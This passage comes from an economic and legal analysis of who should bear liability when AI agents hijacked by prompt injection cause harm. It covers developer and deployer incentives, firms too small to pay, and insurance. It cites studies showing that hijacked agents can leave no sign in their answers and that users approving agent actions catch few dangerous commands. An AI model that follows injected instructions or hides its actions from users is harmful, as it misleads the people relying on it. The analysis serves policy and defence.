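| New liability of $5.10, of which $0.10 is avoidable | $45 | $2.10 | 94.5 |

In the third row, the accidents that training prevents cost more than before, so more training is worthwhile. In the last row, most of the new cost is unavoidable. Deployers sell less, so safer training saves money on fewer units. This outweighs the extra $0.10 that training could save on each unit, and investment falls.

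Total harm can fall even when companies invest less in safety. In the last row, sales fall by 10%, while avoidable accidents per sale rise by less than 6%, so total accidents still fall. Tsoy's formulas imply that total accidents always fall when the law adds liability, because the fall in sales outweighs any increase in accidents per sale. Strict liability therefore still limits activity in this model, even when it leads companies to spend less on care.

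For now, new liability for prompt injection would probably lead developers to invest more in safety, because they can still prevent much of the harm. That could change if more training stops helping much.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The finding that it doesn't matter who bears existing liability holds only if deployers can see the developer's safety investment before they negotiate. If they can't see it, the fee can't depend on it, and a developer that pays for no accidents would have no reason to invest. Making the developer bear part of the loss would give it a reason both to invest and to supervise its deployers. Because deployers find it so hard to judge safety, the liability caps in current contracts probably reduce investment, even though they would not in Tsoy's model.

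The model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that a company can always pay what it owes. It treats accidents as errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This describes a chatbot giving bad legal advice reasonably well, but it is less accurate for prompt injection, because attackers can undo a developer's progress by finding better attacks.

Tsoy argues that competition between developers lowers the fees deployers negotiate but does not change a developer's incentive to invest in safety, as long as switching developers is costly. If switching costs nothing, developers undercut each other until none of them gains anything from supplying deployers. A deployer that uses a freely available model has no fee to negotiate, so it cannot reward the developer for making the model safer. Each such deployer has to pay for its own safety work, and Tsoy finds that total investment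 in safety is generally lower.

Other assumptions about pricing can lead to different conclusions. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled a developer and a deployer that agree how to share revenue before either works on the product. They found that a weak safety standard imposed only on the deployer can make the finished product less safe than no standard would. The developer can do less safety work because it knows the deployer will have to meet the standard anyway. Stronger standards that apply to both companies can avoid this problem and even leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

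This does not happen in Tsoy's model. A standard below the level deployers would have chosen changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats safety costs more simply and leaves out competition between deployers and the details of fee bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, a developer that does less safety work leaves its deployers with more to do, and they then negotiate a lower fee. If the two sides have already agreed how to divide their revenue, the developer avoids much of that loss.

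Both arrangements exist in practice. A business that pays the published price per token can compare the test results of finished models before choosing one. A large customer that commits to a minimum level of spending for several years agrees on part of the price before the developer has trained the models the customer will later use. A weak standard that applied only to deployers would therefore be more likely to backfire with these long-term customers, unless their contracts tied the price to the safety of future models.

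## How should the loss be split when several parties can reduce it?

Dividing each loss between the developer and its deployers can leave at least one of them without enough reason to prevent harm. A better rule would require deployers to take precautions that a court can check, such as limiting an agent's permissions, and make the developer pay for the harm that remains. Outsiders can't easily see how much the developer does for safety, so it needs a financial reason to do enough.

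### The least-cost avoider

A common answer in law and economics is to put the whole loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed an influential version of this idea, which holds liable the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result.

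*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) applies the idea to accidents that either of two parties can prevent alone. If two barges are about to collide, only one has to change course. Having both turn would be wasteful, and the law should put the loss on the one that can turn more cheaply.

In the worked example, the deployers are the least-cost avoiders, because their $2m limits reduce the risk as much as the developer's $4m programme. If only the deployers act, the total yearly cost falls from $20m to $12m, compared with $14m if only the developer acts. The total is lowest, at $11m, when both act, because the developer's programme prevents half of the $10m of harm that remains after the deployers' limits. Relying on the deployers alone would be cheaper only if the programme cost more than $5m.

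The rule also works badly when the parties don't know each other's costs. A developer knows how often attacks succeed in its tests, while a deployer knows what its agent can reach and how much business it would lose by restricting it. Neither can be sure which of them a court would name as the least-cost avoider. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of being named. The programme prevents $10m of harm when the deployers do nothing, but saves the developer only $3m in expected damages, so the developer doesn't run it.

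Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety", because each party pays for its own care but both benefit from it. They find that fines for breaking a safety rule avoid the problem, since a careless party pays the fine whether or not an accident happens. However, they assume an ideal regulator.

### Why sharing the loss is not enough

Suppose instead that the law makes the developer and the deployer each bear a fixed share of every loss. They cannot see each other's precautions, so neither can pay the other to take them.

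| Developer's share of each loss | Who takes precautions | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Deployers | $12m |
| 50% | Deployers | $12m |
| 70% | Either the developer or the deployers, but not both | $14m or $12m |
| 90% | Developer | $14m |
| 100% | Developer | $14m |

No split of the loss gets both the developer and the deployers to act, because the shares they would need to bear add up to at least 120%. Once the deployers have limited their agents, the developer's $4m programme prevents $5m of harm, so the developer recovers that cost only if it bears at least 80% of the loss. Once the developer has acted, the deployers' limits, which cost $2m, also prevent $5m of harm, so the deployers recover that cost only if they bear at least 40%.

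The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members share what they produce together. Suppose that member i makes an effort aᵢ, which costs vᵢ(aᵢ), and that the team's total output is x. The best level of effort is the one at which a little more effort would add as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

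But the member receives only a share of the output, sᵢ(x), and therefore stops at the point where

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that the member receives the whole of each extra dollar. This cannot be true of every member at once, because their shares of a dollar add up to one dollar. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, gives a fuller proof that also covers shares that jump at some level of output. For accidents, the output is the harm the parties avoid, so each party would have to bear the whole of every extra dollar of harm.

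The proof depends on the shares adding up to the total harm. If the law made the parties pay more than the harm, both could have enough reason to act. Suppose for each $10m accident the developer paid $8.5m and the deployer $4.5m, with the extra $3m going to the state. The programme would then save the developer $4.25m a year even after the deployers had acted, and the limits would save the deployers $2.25m after the developer had acted. But the companies would pay for more harm than they cause, and some would give up agents worth having.

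Real precautions also come in degrees. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how much deployers check the work of AI agents. In the model, deployers check less as their share of the harm falls, and stop altogether as that share approaches zero. Checking by one deployer also produces tools and knowledge that others can use, so each has another reason to check too little.

### A duty of care on one party

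Holmström's result assumes that nobody can see what each party does. If a court can see how careful one of two parties was, it can give both a full incentive to take care without making anyone pay more than the harm. Shavell makes this argument about an injurer and a victim who can both take care, and it also applies to a developer and its deployers.

Suppose a deployer pays for an accident only if it failed to limit its agent's permissions, and the developer pays for all other accidents. If the developer runs its programme, a deployer without limits would owe an average of $100,000 a year, so it adopts the limits, which cost $20,000. The developer then pays for all the remaining harm. Its programme reduces that harm from $10m to $5m a year, so it spends the $4m to run it. The total cost with both precautions is $11m.

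The reverse rule, under which the developer pays only if it skipped its programme and the deployers bear everything else, would produce the same total. The choice between the two rules depends mainly on whose care a court can judge. An agent's permissions are software settings, which an expert witness can inspect after an accident if the deployer has kept a record of them. The quality of a developer's safety training is much harder to judge. This favours putting the duty on deployers, although courts would then have to examine many deployers instead of one developer.

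The choice also affects how much each party uses the technology. *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) restates Shavell's result that the party bearing the residual loss chooses the right level of activity, while the other engages in too much. A deployer that has limited its agent would owe nothing for the $50,000 of harm the agent still causes on average each year. The developer could add $50,000 to its fee, but if the fee were flat, a company whose agent reads medical records would pay the same as one whose agent reads restaurant menus. The developer would have to charge more for the riskiest uses, or refuse them, to discourage them.

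Another possibility is to split only the harm that remains when both parties have been careful. *Sharing Residual Liability* describes research showing that this need not weaken either party's care. In the worked example, a careful developer would pay $4m for its programme and half of the remaining $5m in harm, a total of $6.5m. If it skipped the programme, it would owe the full $10m. A careful deployer would pay $45,000, compared with $100,000 if it were careless. But a court would now have to judge the developer's care as well as the deployer's.

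### When the developer's effort is hidden

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled a developer whose effort nobody else can see. Their model concerns ordinary errors, not attacks. An expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses an AI system to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth more to the expert, but under bad conditions it harms an outsider and damages the expert's reputation. Events happen in this order:

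1. The developer privately invests in accuracy, starting from a level that everyone knows, and sets a price.
2. The expert decides whether to buy the system, which then recommends an option.
3. The expert decides whether to pay for a check, which catches some hallucinations but not all.
4. The expert chooses an option.

Accuracy here means the chance that the system has sound information. When it does not, its recommendation is a coin toss, which is still right half the time.

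If the expert is liable for harm, she checks whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer invests nothing, because it doesn't pay for harm and cannot charge more for an improvement that the expert cannot see. If everyone could see the developer's investment, expert liability would lead both parties to make the best choices.

If the developer is liable when the expert follows a wrong recommendation, it does invest, but still less than would be ideal. The expert also has less reason to check, and may accept a favourable recommendation without looking further unless she is very worried about her reputation.

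Which rule is better depends on how accurate the system already is. In an example from De Chiara and colleagues, a risky option is worth 4 to the expert, and harm costs the outsider 20 and the expert 4 in lost reputation. Conditions are bad 30% of the time. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas give the following results.

| Accuracy before investment | Who is liable | Does the expert check a favourable recommendation? | Final accuracy | Chance of harm | Total gain |
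|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | 2.19 |

With these numbers, developer liability becomes better once the starting accuracy passes about 65%. As the technology improves, a check finds fewer hallucinations but costs the same, and it makes the expert discard some recommendations that were right by luck. Above about 89%, she stops checking even when she is liable, so making her liable has no advantage.

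Harm is still more common under developer liability at 80%. The total gain is higher because the expert takes more good opportunities, and because the model assumes that outsiders are fully compensated for every harm. If many victims recover nothing, as is likely after a data leak, the higher total gain is a much weaker reason to prefer developer liability.

Better checking can also reduce the developer's investment. Let q be the chance of bad conditions and H the harm. If the expert doesn't check, a liable developer saves qH/2 for each unit of accuracy it adds. The division by two reflects the coin toss. If she checks and catches a share m of hallucinations, the saving is only

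(1 − m)qH/2

With a harm of 20 and a 30% chance of bad conditions, the developer saves 1.5 per unit when checks catch half of all hallucinations, but only 0.6 when they catch 80%. It makes sense for the developer to invest somewhat less, because the checks prevent some of the harm. But the developer ignores the expert's cost of checking, so it may cut its investment too far.

A third rule resembles the duty of care on deployers. The expert is liable if she doesn't check, and the developer is liable if she does. This rule can give both parties a reason to act when checking is worthwhile and the expert can prove that she checked and what she found. It leaves few cases in which simply making the expert liable would be better. But if the system is accurate enough that she doesn't bother to check, the developer owes nothing and stops investing, so ordinary developer liability is better.

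The third rule can also encourage an expert to check the AI's output without acting on what she finds. If she does not have to prove what she found and cares little about her reputation, she may discover a hallucination, take the risky option anyway and leave the developer to pay.

These results need some adjustment for prompt injection. Attackers choose what a hijacked agent does, so its errors are more harmful than random ones. The economic model also treats improvements in technology as lasting, but an AI model that resists today's attacks may fail against next month's. A legislator therefore could not safely wait to make developers liable until their AI models reached some level of robustness on a test.

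### The same question for ordinary software

August and Tunca studied a similar problem in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), before businesses used AI agents. They considered zero-day attacks, in which hackers exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch, and compared three policies: making the vendor pay for losses, making it pay customers' patching costs, and setting government security standards.

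When vendors could invest in security, making them pay for losses increased investment and total welfare only if zero-day attacks were sufficiently unlikely, and security standards could then work even better. If zero-day attacks were common and patching was not too expensive, the best policy was to make vendors pay part of the patching costs.

According to August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, making vendors liable for losses often has disappointing results because, even when liability leads a vendor to invest more, the vendor also raises its price to limit how many people use the software and how much it might owe. Customers who don't patch add to the problem because attackers can use their machines to reach others.

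The case against liability for losses is weaker when a hijacked agent harms outsiders. In August and Tunca's research, the losses fall on the software's users, who get something in return for the risk. When the harm falls on people who get nothing from an agent, the higher price caused by liability can prevent deployments that do more harm than good.

Subsidising customers' precautions is more promising for AI. August suggests price discounts for customers who agree to keep their software patched. A developer could offer similar discounts to deployers that limit an agent's permissions. Suppose the developer in the worked example is liable for all harm and already runs its programme, while the deployers take no care. A $30,000 discount for each deployer that limits its agent would cost the developer $3m a year and save it $5m in damages. Each deployer would be $10,000 better off after paying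 for the limits, and the total cost would fall from $14m to $11m. The developer would have to verify the limits, which is easier if the agent runs on the developer's servers.

### What can a user do about an attack she cannot see?

Users can do less than either company to reduce the loss. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that an agent can follow an attacker's instruction and leave no sign of it in the answer the user receives, in which case reading the answer more carefully would not reveal the attack.

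People also miss faults they have a chance to find. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or misread evidence of it. The defects were not attacks, but an attacker would have even more reason to make a harmful action look normal.

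Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. But in a test reported by the blog Hyrax, people who saw dangerous commands stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

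An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in replacing human approval, because agents can then work longer without interruption. But the large gap suggests that the developer or deployer can often do this kind of checking better than the user.

A legal rule that treated any human approval as reasonable care would therefore give deployers a cheap way to avoid liability. In the worked example, a deployer that takes no precautions causes an average of $200,000 of harm a year. If people spot hijackings as often as they spotted dangerous commands in the test, adding an approval step would stop 13.6% of them. That would prevent $27,200 of harm a year, compared with $100,000 from limiting the agent's permissions. If a court accepted the approval step as sufficient care, the deployer would not be liable for the remaining $172,800.

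De Chiara and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. If checks caught only 13.6% of hallucinations and the model's other values stayed the same, making the expert liable would never be better than making the developer liable, however accurate the system was. They also find that when a decision is low-risk, a rule that shifts liability to the developer after a check can lead the expert to check only to protect herself. This is more likely when the check is bad at finding errors, because she escapes liability whenever it finds nothing.

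Human approval can still count as real care. According to Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a long series of small requests. A person who rarely has to approve payments, and who sees the exact recipient and amount, has a reasonable chance of stopping a fraudulent one. A deployer could occasionally insert harmless test requests that users should refuse, and courts and insurers could judge the approval step by how many of them users do refuse.

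It is fair to expect users to take simple precautions that don't depend on spotting an attack, such as staying logged out of accounts the task doesn't need. A user who ignores a clear warning to do so could reasonably bear part of the loss. But that does not justify consumer terms that make users responsible for actions they could not see.

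## What if the party held liable cannot pay?

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Many businesses that run AI agents are small enough for this to matter. Requiring the developer to cover what a small deployer can't pay can restore much of the incentive to prevent harm, but some catastrophes would cost more than even the developer could pay.

### Care by a company with few assets

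Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how limited assets change the two main liability rules. As before, x is the company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm, and x\* the level of care that is best for everyone together. Let y be the company's assets, which are less than h. If the company is strictly liable and cares only about average losses, it minimises

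x + p(x)y

when the total cost to everyone is x + p(x)h. An extra dollar of care saves the company less than it saves everyone together, so the company stops short of x\*. If y is low enough, it takes no care at all.

Under negligence, a company that spends x\* owes nothing for accidents. It therefore takes reasonable care as long as

x\* ≤ x + p(x)y

for every lower level of care x. Some companies meet this condition even though their assets are less than h and they would take too little care under strict liability.

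Negligence has this advantage only because some risk remains. If x\* prevented every accident, a company with few assets would behave the same way under both rules.

Suppose each of the 100 deployers in the worked example is strictly liable but has only $1m. An accident does $10m of harm but costs the deployer $1m. Limiting an agent's permissions cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, which saves the deployer $10,000 a year on average. The limits cost $20,000, so the deployer does not adopt them.

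The deployers would not pay for the developer's programme either. It would prevent an average of one accident a year and save the deployers a total of $1m, but it costs $4m. With neither precaution, two accidents a year do $20m of harm. The deployers pay $2m of this and outsiders bear the other $18m.

A deployer's choice depends on its assets and on the liability rule.

| Deployer's assets | Yearly cost without limits | Yearly cost with limits, strict liability | Yearly cost with limits, negligence | Does it adopt the limits? |
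|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | No |
| $1m | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | Not under strict liability; breaks even under negligence |
| $1.5m | $30,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | Only under negligence |
| $3m | $60,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| $10m | $200,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

The limits pay for themselves once assets reach $1m under negligence or $2m under strict liability. Both thresholds double if the developer runs its programme, because the limits then prevent fewer accidents.

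Shavell's model treats care as effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule. If an accident would take everything a company has, any money it has already spent on safety is money it can no longer lose, so safety effectively costs it less. With these figures, the effect only lowers the threshold under strict liability from $2m to $1.98m, because accidents are rare.

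A deployer with $1m can't lose more than $1m in total, whether the money goes to victims or to investigators, so a small deployer's own losses from a data breach don't solve the problem.

Companies with few assets also use risky agents too much. Without precautions, each agent causes $200,000 of expected harm a year, but a deployer with $1m in assets expects to pay only $20,000 of it. It will therefore run an agent that saves it $30,000 a year, even though the agent leaves society as a whole $170,000 a year worse off.

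The law could require every deployer to have enough assets to pay for an accident. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a requirement may keep companies out of an activity they ought to take part in. Suppose an agent saves its deployer $130,000 a year and causes $50,000 of expected harm after both precautions. The agent is worth having, but a $10m minimum would bar a deployer with $1m from using it. Compulsory insurance would let that deployer pay a premium instead, though insurance can lead deployers to take less care if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are.

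### When the harm exceeds a developer's assets

Large developers have far more money than most deployers, but they can also cause far more harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that accident law can't give a company enough financial reason to prevent harm that exceeds its resources. They add that judges sometimes limit damages for very large accidents because such liability seems unfair or socially undesirable to the judges.

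Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5bn in assets whose model could do $200bn of damage. The chance of this catastrophe is 2% if the developer takes no precautions, and the developer can reduce it by choosing one of three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Strictly liable developer's expected total cost | Expected total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
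| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society as a whole. A strictly liable developer would choose the basic one, which leaves the chance of catastrophe ten times as high. It would prefer the advanced regime only if it had more than $8bn in assets, and the comprehensive one only if it had more than $37.5bn.

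Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for a negligence rule. He thinks it would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely courts' judgments follow the reduction in risk.

With his figures, the developer has enough incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. If courts regarded the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would comply, because doing so would cost $50m, while the basic regime would cost $60m including expected damages. But it would never spend $200m on the comprehensive regime, however courts set the standard, because it expects to lose only $100m if it takes no precautions. It would need at least $30bn in assets for the comprehensive regime to be worthwhile under negligence.

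A court that demanded the comprehensive regime would therefore get less safety than one that demanded the advanced regime, because the developer would choose the basic regime rather than meet the higher standard. Courts would also have to be fairly predictable. If the basic regime never counted as reasonable care, the developer would adopt the advanced regime only if it thought a court was at least 60% likely to accept it.

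Ramakrishnan also notes that when a company makes such decisions, its lawyers can argue under negligence, but not under strict liability, that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy.

A developer with limited assets also has little reason to make a catastrophe smaller. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1tn in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries the same chance of $5tn. If the developer has less than $1tn and is strictly liable, it will choose the more profitable release, since it would lose everything in either catastrophe.

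The size of an accident matters for prompt injection because many deployers run the same model, so one attack can harm many of them. Suppose a new attack leaks data at 10,000 deployers in one week and does $10m of harm at each, or $100bn in total. A system for quickly shutting down hijacked agents might confine the attack to 1,000 deployers and prevent $90bn of that harm. But a strictly liable developer with $5bn in assets would save no money by having the system, because the remaining $10bn of harm would still bankrupt it.

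### How much could a developer pay?

The largest technology companies have much more than $5bn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of about $100bn for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business to draw on.

A company that spends heavily on AI may still be unable to pay large damages. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that large American technology companies would spend more than $700bn on AI that year. Victims cannot collect money already spent on salaries or electricity. Data centres and chips can be sold, but they may fetch much less than they cost, and lenders may have first claim on the proceeds.

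Market value can be an even more misleading guide to what a company can pay. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13bn to spend on growth, at a valuation of $183bn. That cash was about 7% of the valuation. Most of the rest reflected profits that investors hoped Anthropic would make later. That value could disappear after a catastrophe, and victims generally can't make shareholders pay the difference personally.

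However, market value does matter for deterrence. Shareholders usually lose their stakes when a bankrupt company can't pay its creditors, so they have reason to protect its future profits as well as its cash. If the owners in Ramakrishnan's example stood to lose a business worth $183bn, they would want the comprehensive regime even under strict liability. A developer may therefore take care to avoid an accident even if it couldn't fully pay for the damage. This incentive is weaker if the business is already failing and its owners have little left to lose.

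Large companies in other industries have left big claims unpaid. According to *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency sought pollution clean-up costs of $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn from the mining company Asarco and $2.1bn from the chemical company Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

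### Making the developer cover the shortfall

If a deployer can't pay, the law can hold liable someone else who has money and can influence the risk. Shavell discusses this remedy in general terms, with examples such as making employers liable for harm their employees cause. A developer can influence the risk through how it trains its model and the conditions it sets on the model's use.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies products whose users may harm other people. Hay and Spier find that if users can pay for all the harm they cause, it is more efficient to hold them liable than to hold the manufacturer liable. Users then have reason to be careful and to pay more for a safer product, provided they can tell how safe it is. Deployers of AI models often can't tell how safe a model is.

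If users are all alike but have limited assets, the most efficient rule is what Hay and Spier call "residual-manufacturer liability". The user pays as much of the damages as it can, and the manufacturer pays the rest.

In the worked example, a strictly liable deployer with $1m would pay $1m of each $10m accident, and the developer would pay the other $9m. If the deployers took no precautions, the developer would run its $4m programme, because preventing one accident a year would save the developer $9m.

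The developer would then have a reason to make its deployers more careful. With the programme running, limits on every agent would prevent another half an accident a year, saving the developer $4.5m. The limits would save each deployer only $5,000, which is $15,000 less than they cost. To persuade deployers to adopt them, a discount of the kind described earlier would now need to be only slightly more than $15,000 per deployer, or about $1.5m in total. Both precautions would then be taken, and the total yearly cost would fall to $11m, the lowest possible.

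Without this backstop, the rule that makes deployers liable only if they don't limit their agents can fail. A deployer with $900,000 would rather face an expected loss of $18,000 a year than spend $20,000 on limits. Because the deployer had broken its duty, the developer would owe nothing and would not run its programme, so neither would take precautions. If the developer had to pay whatever a careless deployer could not, it would again have a reason to run the programme.

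The rule works less well when deployers differ. Hay and Spier find that it distorts how much of a product people buy if those willing to pay more for it are also more, or less, likely to cause harm. Suppose half of the deployers run agents that each cause $20,000 of unpaid harm a year, while the other half run more valuable agents that each cause $160,000. If the developer can't tell them apart, it might charge every deployer $90,000 a year to cover the damages. A deployer that saves $60,000 a year by using one of the safer agents would then stop using the agent, although its benefits exceed the harm by $40,000. Deployers that could pay for their own accidents would also help to pay for those that couldn't. The developer could reduce both problems by charging according to what an agent can access and how much money its deployer has.

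Current law sometimes has a similar effect, because a victim who wins a case against the developer can often collect the full amount from the developer. A small deployer's promise to reimburse the developer is then worth no more than the deployer's assets. But victims of leaked data will rarely win a case against the developer, so they would usually bear the shortfall themselves.

### Evidence from factories and oil wells

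Akey and Appel tested whether companies take less care when they can leave cleanup costs with an insolvent subsidiary. They used a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, courts in some regions held parent companies responsible if they controlled a subsidiary or could have controlled it. Afterwards, a parent was responsible as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility.

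The decision changed little in regions whose courts already followed a narrow rule. Akey and Appel could therefore compare factories there with factories in regions where parent companies gained protection, including factories that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, factories in the regions with new protection released 5–9% more toxic waste onto land than factories in the other regions.

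The factories made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, but they did not produce more goods or employ more people. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's model would predict. The effect was modest, perhaps because parent companies still risked losing their investments in their subsidiaries and because other environmental laws still applied.

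The 2008 *Apex Oil* ruling made it harder for some companies to escape cleanup obligations through bankruptcy, so their creditors had more to lose. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that lenders charged the affected companies more, and that the affected companies close to bankruptcy reduced their pollution. Investors and lenders might likewise press an AI developer to take more care if a catastrophe could cost them money.

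Texas provides evidence about small companies. In 2001, it passed a law requiring oil and gas firms to buy cover for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened when the requirement took effect. Starting in March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would apply to them.

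According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, four-fifths of these firms had yearly revenue of about $1m or less. The share of all firms leaving the industry each year rose by five or six percentage points from about 10%, and the smallest firms accounted for most of the increase.

| Outcome | Before the requirement | After it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
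| Largest fifth of firms leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells that departing firms abandoned each month | About 16 | About 3 |

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms as the requirement began to apply to them. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, ended.

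Firms also broke the state's rules about 23% less often. This result is less certain because it compares the industry before and after the change, and other things may have changed over the same period. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, so a general improvement across the industry is a less likely explanation. Some firms improved their practices, but others cut production, and many of the firms with the worst records left the industry. The Texas results support Shavell's prediction that companies with few assets take too little care and also do too much risky work.

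Large companies can also avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small ones. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) compared American industries with different levels of risk to workers' long-term health. It estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is weaker than the Texas study's, because hazardous industries may differ from others in ways that also favour small firms.

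More recent evidence comes from the sale of old oil and gas wells. An owner has to seal a well when it stops producing, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold to firms with lower revenue. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that five years after a sale, wells no longer in production were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that had not been sold. The gap was about nine points when a large firm sold to a small one.

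Companies may also have had reasons other than avoiding liability for these sales. Small firms can have lower running costs, and the wells they bought were more likely to keep producing, though in smaller amounts. Businesses could have similarly mixed reasons for hiring a small specialist to run an AI agent on their customers' records. The specialist might do the work more cheaply, and American law generally does not make a business pay for an independent contractor's carelessness. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the customers might have a claim only against a specialist with very little money.

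## Does insurance restore the incentive or weaken it?

Insurance gives a company a reason to be careful if the price or terms of its cover depend on its precautions, and weakens that reason if they don't. In early 2026, most cover for AI agents didn't depend on precautions in this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies that don't mention AI and whose prices take no account of it.

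### Premiums that track care

Suppose each deployer in the worked example has to pay for all the harm its agent causes, and buys insurance for the full amount. Without precautions, the average harm is $200,000 a year, so the yearly premium is also $200,000, leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit. Limiting the agent's permissions costs $20,000 and halves the harm. If the insurer can't tell which deployers have done this, it charges them all the same premium, and a deployer that limits its agent is $20,000 worse off. Insurance then removes the incentive to limit permissions that a deployer with enough assets to pay for the harm would otherwise have had.

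If the insurer inspects the permissions, it can charge $100,000 to deployers with limits and $200,000 to the rest. A deployer that adopts the limits is $80,000 better off, so inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

This works even for a judgment-proof deployer. A deployer with $1m in assets saves only $10,000 a year by limiting its agent if it is uninsured, but $100,000 if it has insurance that includes inspections. Its own expected loss without insurance is only $20,000 a year, though, so it would not buy the insurance unless the law or a large customer required it.

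A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays itself, gives some incentive without any inspection. But here the deductible would have to be more than $2m before the limits saved the customer more than they cost, and a small deployer could not pay that much.

Insurers could also strengthen the developer's incentive. An insurer covering all 100 deployers could run the $1m test of models that each deployer would rather leave to the others. If the insurer found that one developer's programme halved the risk, it could charge that developer's customers $100,000 less, and they would then pay more for the model. Competing insurers would have the same problem as the deployers, since each could wait for a rival to run the test and then copy its prices.

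### What insurers covered in 2026

Trout and colleagues published their account of the market in July. They have a commercial interest in the market's growth because Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several coauthors work for insurers and brokers.

Insurers are trying to end "silent" cover, which is cover under policies that don't mention AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions. The standard definition of generative AI includes any system that learns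 from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, so it includes the models that run agents.

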